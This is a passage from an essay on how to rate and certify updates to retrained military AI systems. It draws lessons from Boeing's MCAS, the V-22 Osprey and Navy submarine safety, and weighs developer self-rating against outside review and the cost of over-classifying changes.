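The MCAS redesign appeared in Boeing's requirement sheets as a new number, so anyone who had them could see that something had changed, but a retrained AI model can behave differently while every requirement stays the same. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that AI systems need continual retraining because they will certainly meet conditions missing from their training data. Testers must then check each new version in both old and new conditions. The study found the US Air Force unprepared for such frequent updates.

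Standards for these updates are also immature. *Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation* (Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for building a certification standard for military aviation AI, but the first version of the standard does not cover model updates.

For a retrained model, developers can follow the rules only by measuring its behavior and comparing its mistakes with those of the last fully assessed version. Flight testing offers a partial guide. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor describes how test crews start with the conditions they understand best and move step by step toward an aircraft's limits, but warns that the limits of an AI that keeps learning may keep changing. Retraining raises a similar problem, because testers cannot assume that a new version is still safe where the old one was.

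The comparison with MCAS is weaker still because military AI faces enemies. The faults that set off MCAS were accidents, so engineers could use the vanes' service record to estimate how often they would fail. The error rate of one in 1,000 in the counter-drone example also describes accidents, but an enemy who learned what confuses the model might fly a drone to provoke a shot while a helicopter was nearby. Raters of military AI therefore have to consider which errors an opponent could cause on purpose, and reconsider a rating when the opponent's tactics change.

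Secrecy limits who can check these judgments. Foreign regulators, accident investigators and congressional staff all examined MCAS and published what they found. Barkett and colleagues want an AI counterpart to the NTSB that would publish its findings in full, but a full report on a weapon would reveal its weaknesses to the enemy. Reviewers with security clearances could do some of this work, though there would be fewer of them and they might share more of the program's assumptions. Still, secretive organizations can be very safe. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) attributes the US Navy submarine force's extremely low accident rates to rigorous procedures such as its SUBSAFE program.

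Most of the military accepts more risk than an airline could. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents accounted for nearly 32 percent of all service members' deaths. Bellotti suggests that the military set an "error budget", the number of errors a mission can tolerate in a given period. A commander might reasonably allow a larger budget during an attack than on a quiet day.

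This affects how a commander uses a rating more than the rating itself, because nobody can knowingly accept a risk that has been underestimated. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow pattern that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre points out that the Department of Defense did not knowingly accept these deaths in order to get the aircraft. A commander also cannot accept a risk for civilians or allied crews as easily as for the unit's own members.

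Barkett and colleagues acknowledge some limits to their comparison. AI developers discuss the dangers of their work much more openly than Boeing did, and a company that revises its safety policy may be learning from experience rather than drifting. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety information or competitors' releases. The same check could work for ratings in a military program. If "minor" ratings became more common shortly before delivery deadlines, an auditor would have good reason to examine those ratings.

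### The case for letting developers rate their own changes

The main argument for delegating certification work to Boeing, that developers know their own systems best, also applies to AI. A 2019 opinion article in the Deseret News criticizes how much the FAA delegated but says companies have financial reasons to avoid accidents. *The FAA Is Not to Blame for Letting Boeing Self-Certify*, a View from the Wing blog post, counts about 400 certification engineers at the FAA and 45,000 engineers at Boeing, and says it would be undesirable for the best engineers to leave design work for oversight. AirInsight's *The Future and the FAA* says fully analyzing software would take nearly as long as developing it.

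These are good reasons not to have outsiders repeat all of a developer's work, but weaker reasons to let the developer make the final decision on a rating, because checking a rating takes much less effort. In the counter-drone example, an outsider with the old and new settings and a list of the aircraft using the base could find the problem in an afternoon.

The financial argument also does little to prevent mistakes like Boeing's. The company had strong commercial reasons to avoid the two crashes, but it believed that crews could handle an MCAS failure. A developer who thinks an accident is unlikely will worry more about a delay, which is certain and immediate.

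A workable compromise would have the developer propose and explain every rating. An outsider would have to agree to the rating if the update affected the system's authority, operating conditions or inputs, or the time operators have to intervene. Other ratings would stand unless an audit overturned them. Developers could still misjudge which updates needed outside agreement, so the audits would have to cover that decision too.

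### What over-classification costs

Rating too many changes as important also does harm. In the University of York article, McDermid warns that overly restrictive rules can keep safe systems out of use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found significant, wide-ranging barriers to the US military's adoption of AI, in peacetime and even during a limited war.

Suppose a program produces 200 updates a year and its reviewers can fully assess 25. If 10 percent of the updates need full assessment, the reviewers can keep up. If cautious raters send them 30 percent, the backlog grows by 35 updates a year, and some of those will be urgent repairs. Developers may respond by combining many changes into one large release, which is harder to assess, or by leaving known faults unfixed.

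A slow repair can be deadly, as it was when a second MAX crashed while Boeing was still correcting MCAS. Regulators could have prevented that crash by grounding the aircraft, but a base under attack may not be able to turn off its defenses while it waits for a fix.

The counter-drone example can include the harm from delaying the update. Suppose 10 fast drones attack the base every 100 days, the update stops eight of them, and stopping each one saves half a life on average. The update would then save four lives every 100 days. If each mistaken shot destroyed a helicopter with four people on board, the 0.4 shots in the table would take 1.6 lives. On these figures, a two-week delay for testing would lose about a third of a life on balance, so a commander would have a reasonable case for releasing the update at once.

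That case depends on a guess that the operators would fail to cancel only a fifth of the false countdowns. If they failed to cancel half, the update would cause as many deaths as it prevented. The commander could not know which figure was closer without the trials that the small-edit route skips.

A temporary restriction would work better than either an unrestricted release or a two-week wait. Suppose turning off automatic fire whenever friendly aircraft were due removed 90 percent of the dangerous passes and 10 percent of the protection. The update would then save 3.6 lives and cause 0.16 deaths, or 0.8 deaths if operators missed every false countdown. The base could install the update the same day and lift the restriction after successful trials. This also fits the advice in Hart's letter to deal with hazards through design and rely less on pilots to contain them.

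A slow military program is not necessarily a safe one, because it can still rush the most important step. Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight, even though the program took 25 years to get from conception to operational deployment.

Commanders could get around the rules by repeatedly extending emergency releases. Each release should have an end date, and any extension should need approval from someone who is not responsible for the unit's results. If the date passes without the required trials, the unit should return to the last fully assessed version, which the developer must keep ready to install. In the example, that version cannot fire at the new drones, so the commander would have a strong reason to have the trials completed on time.
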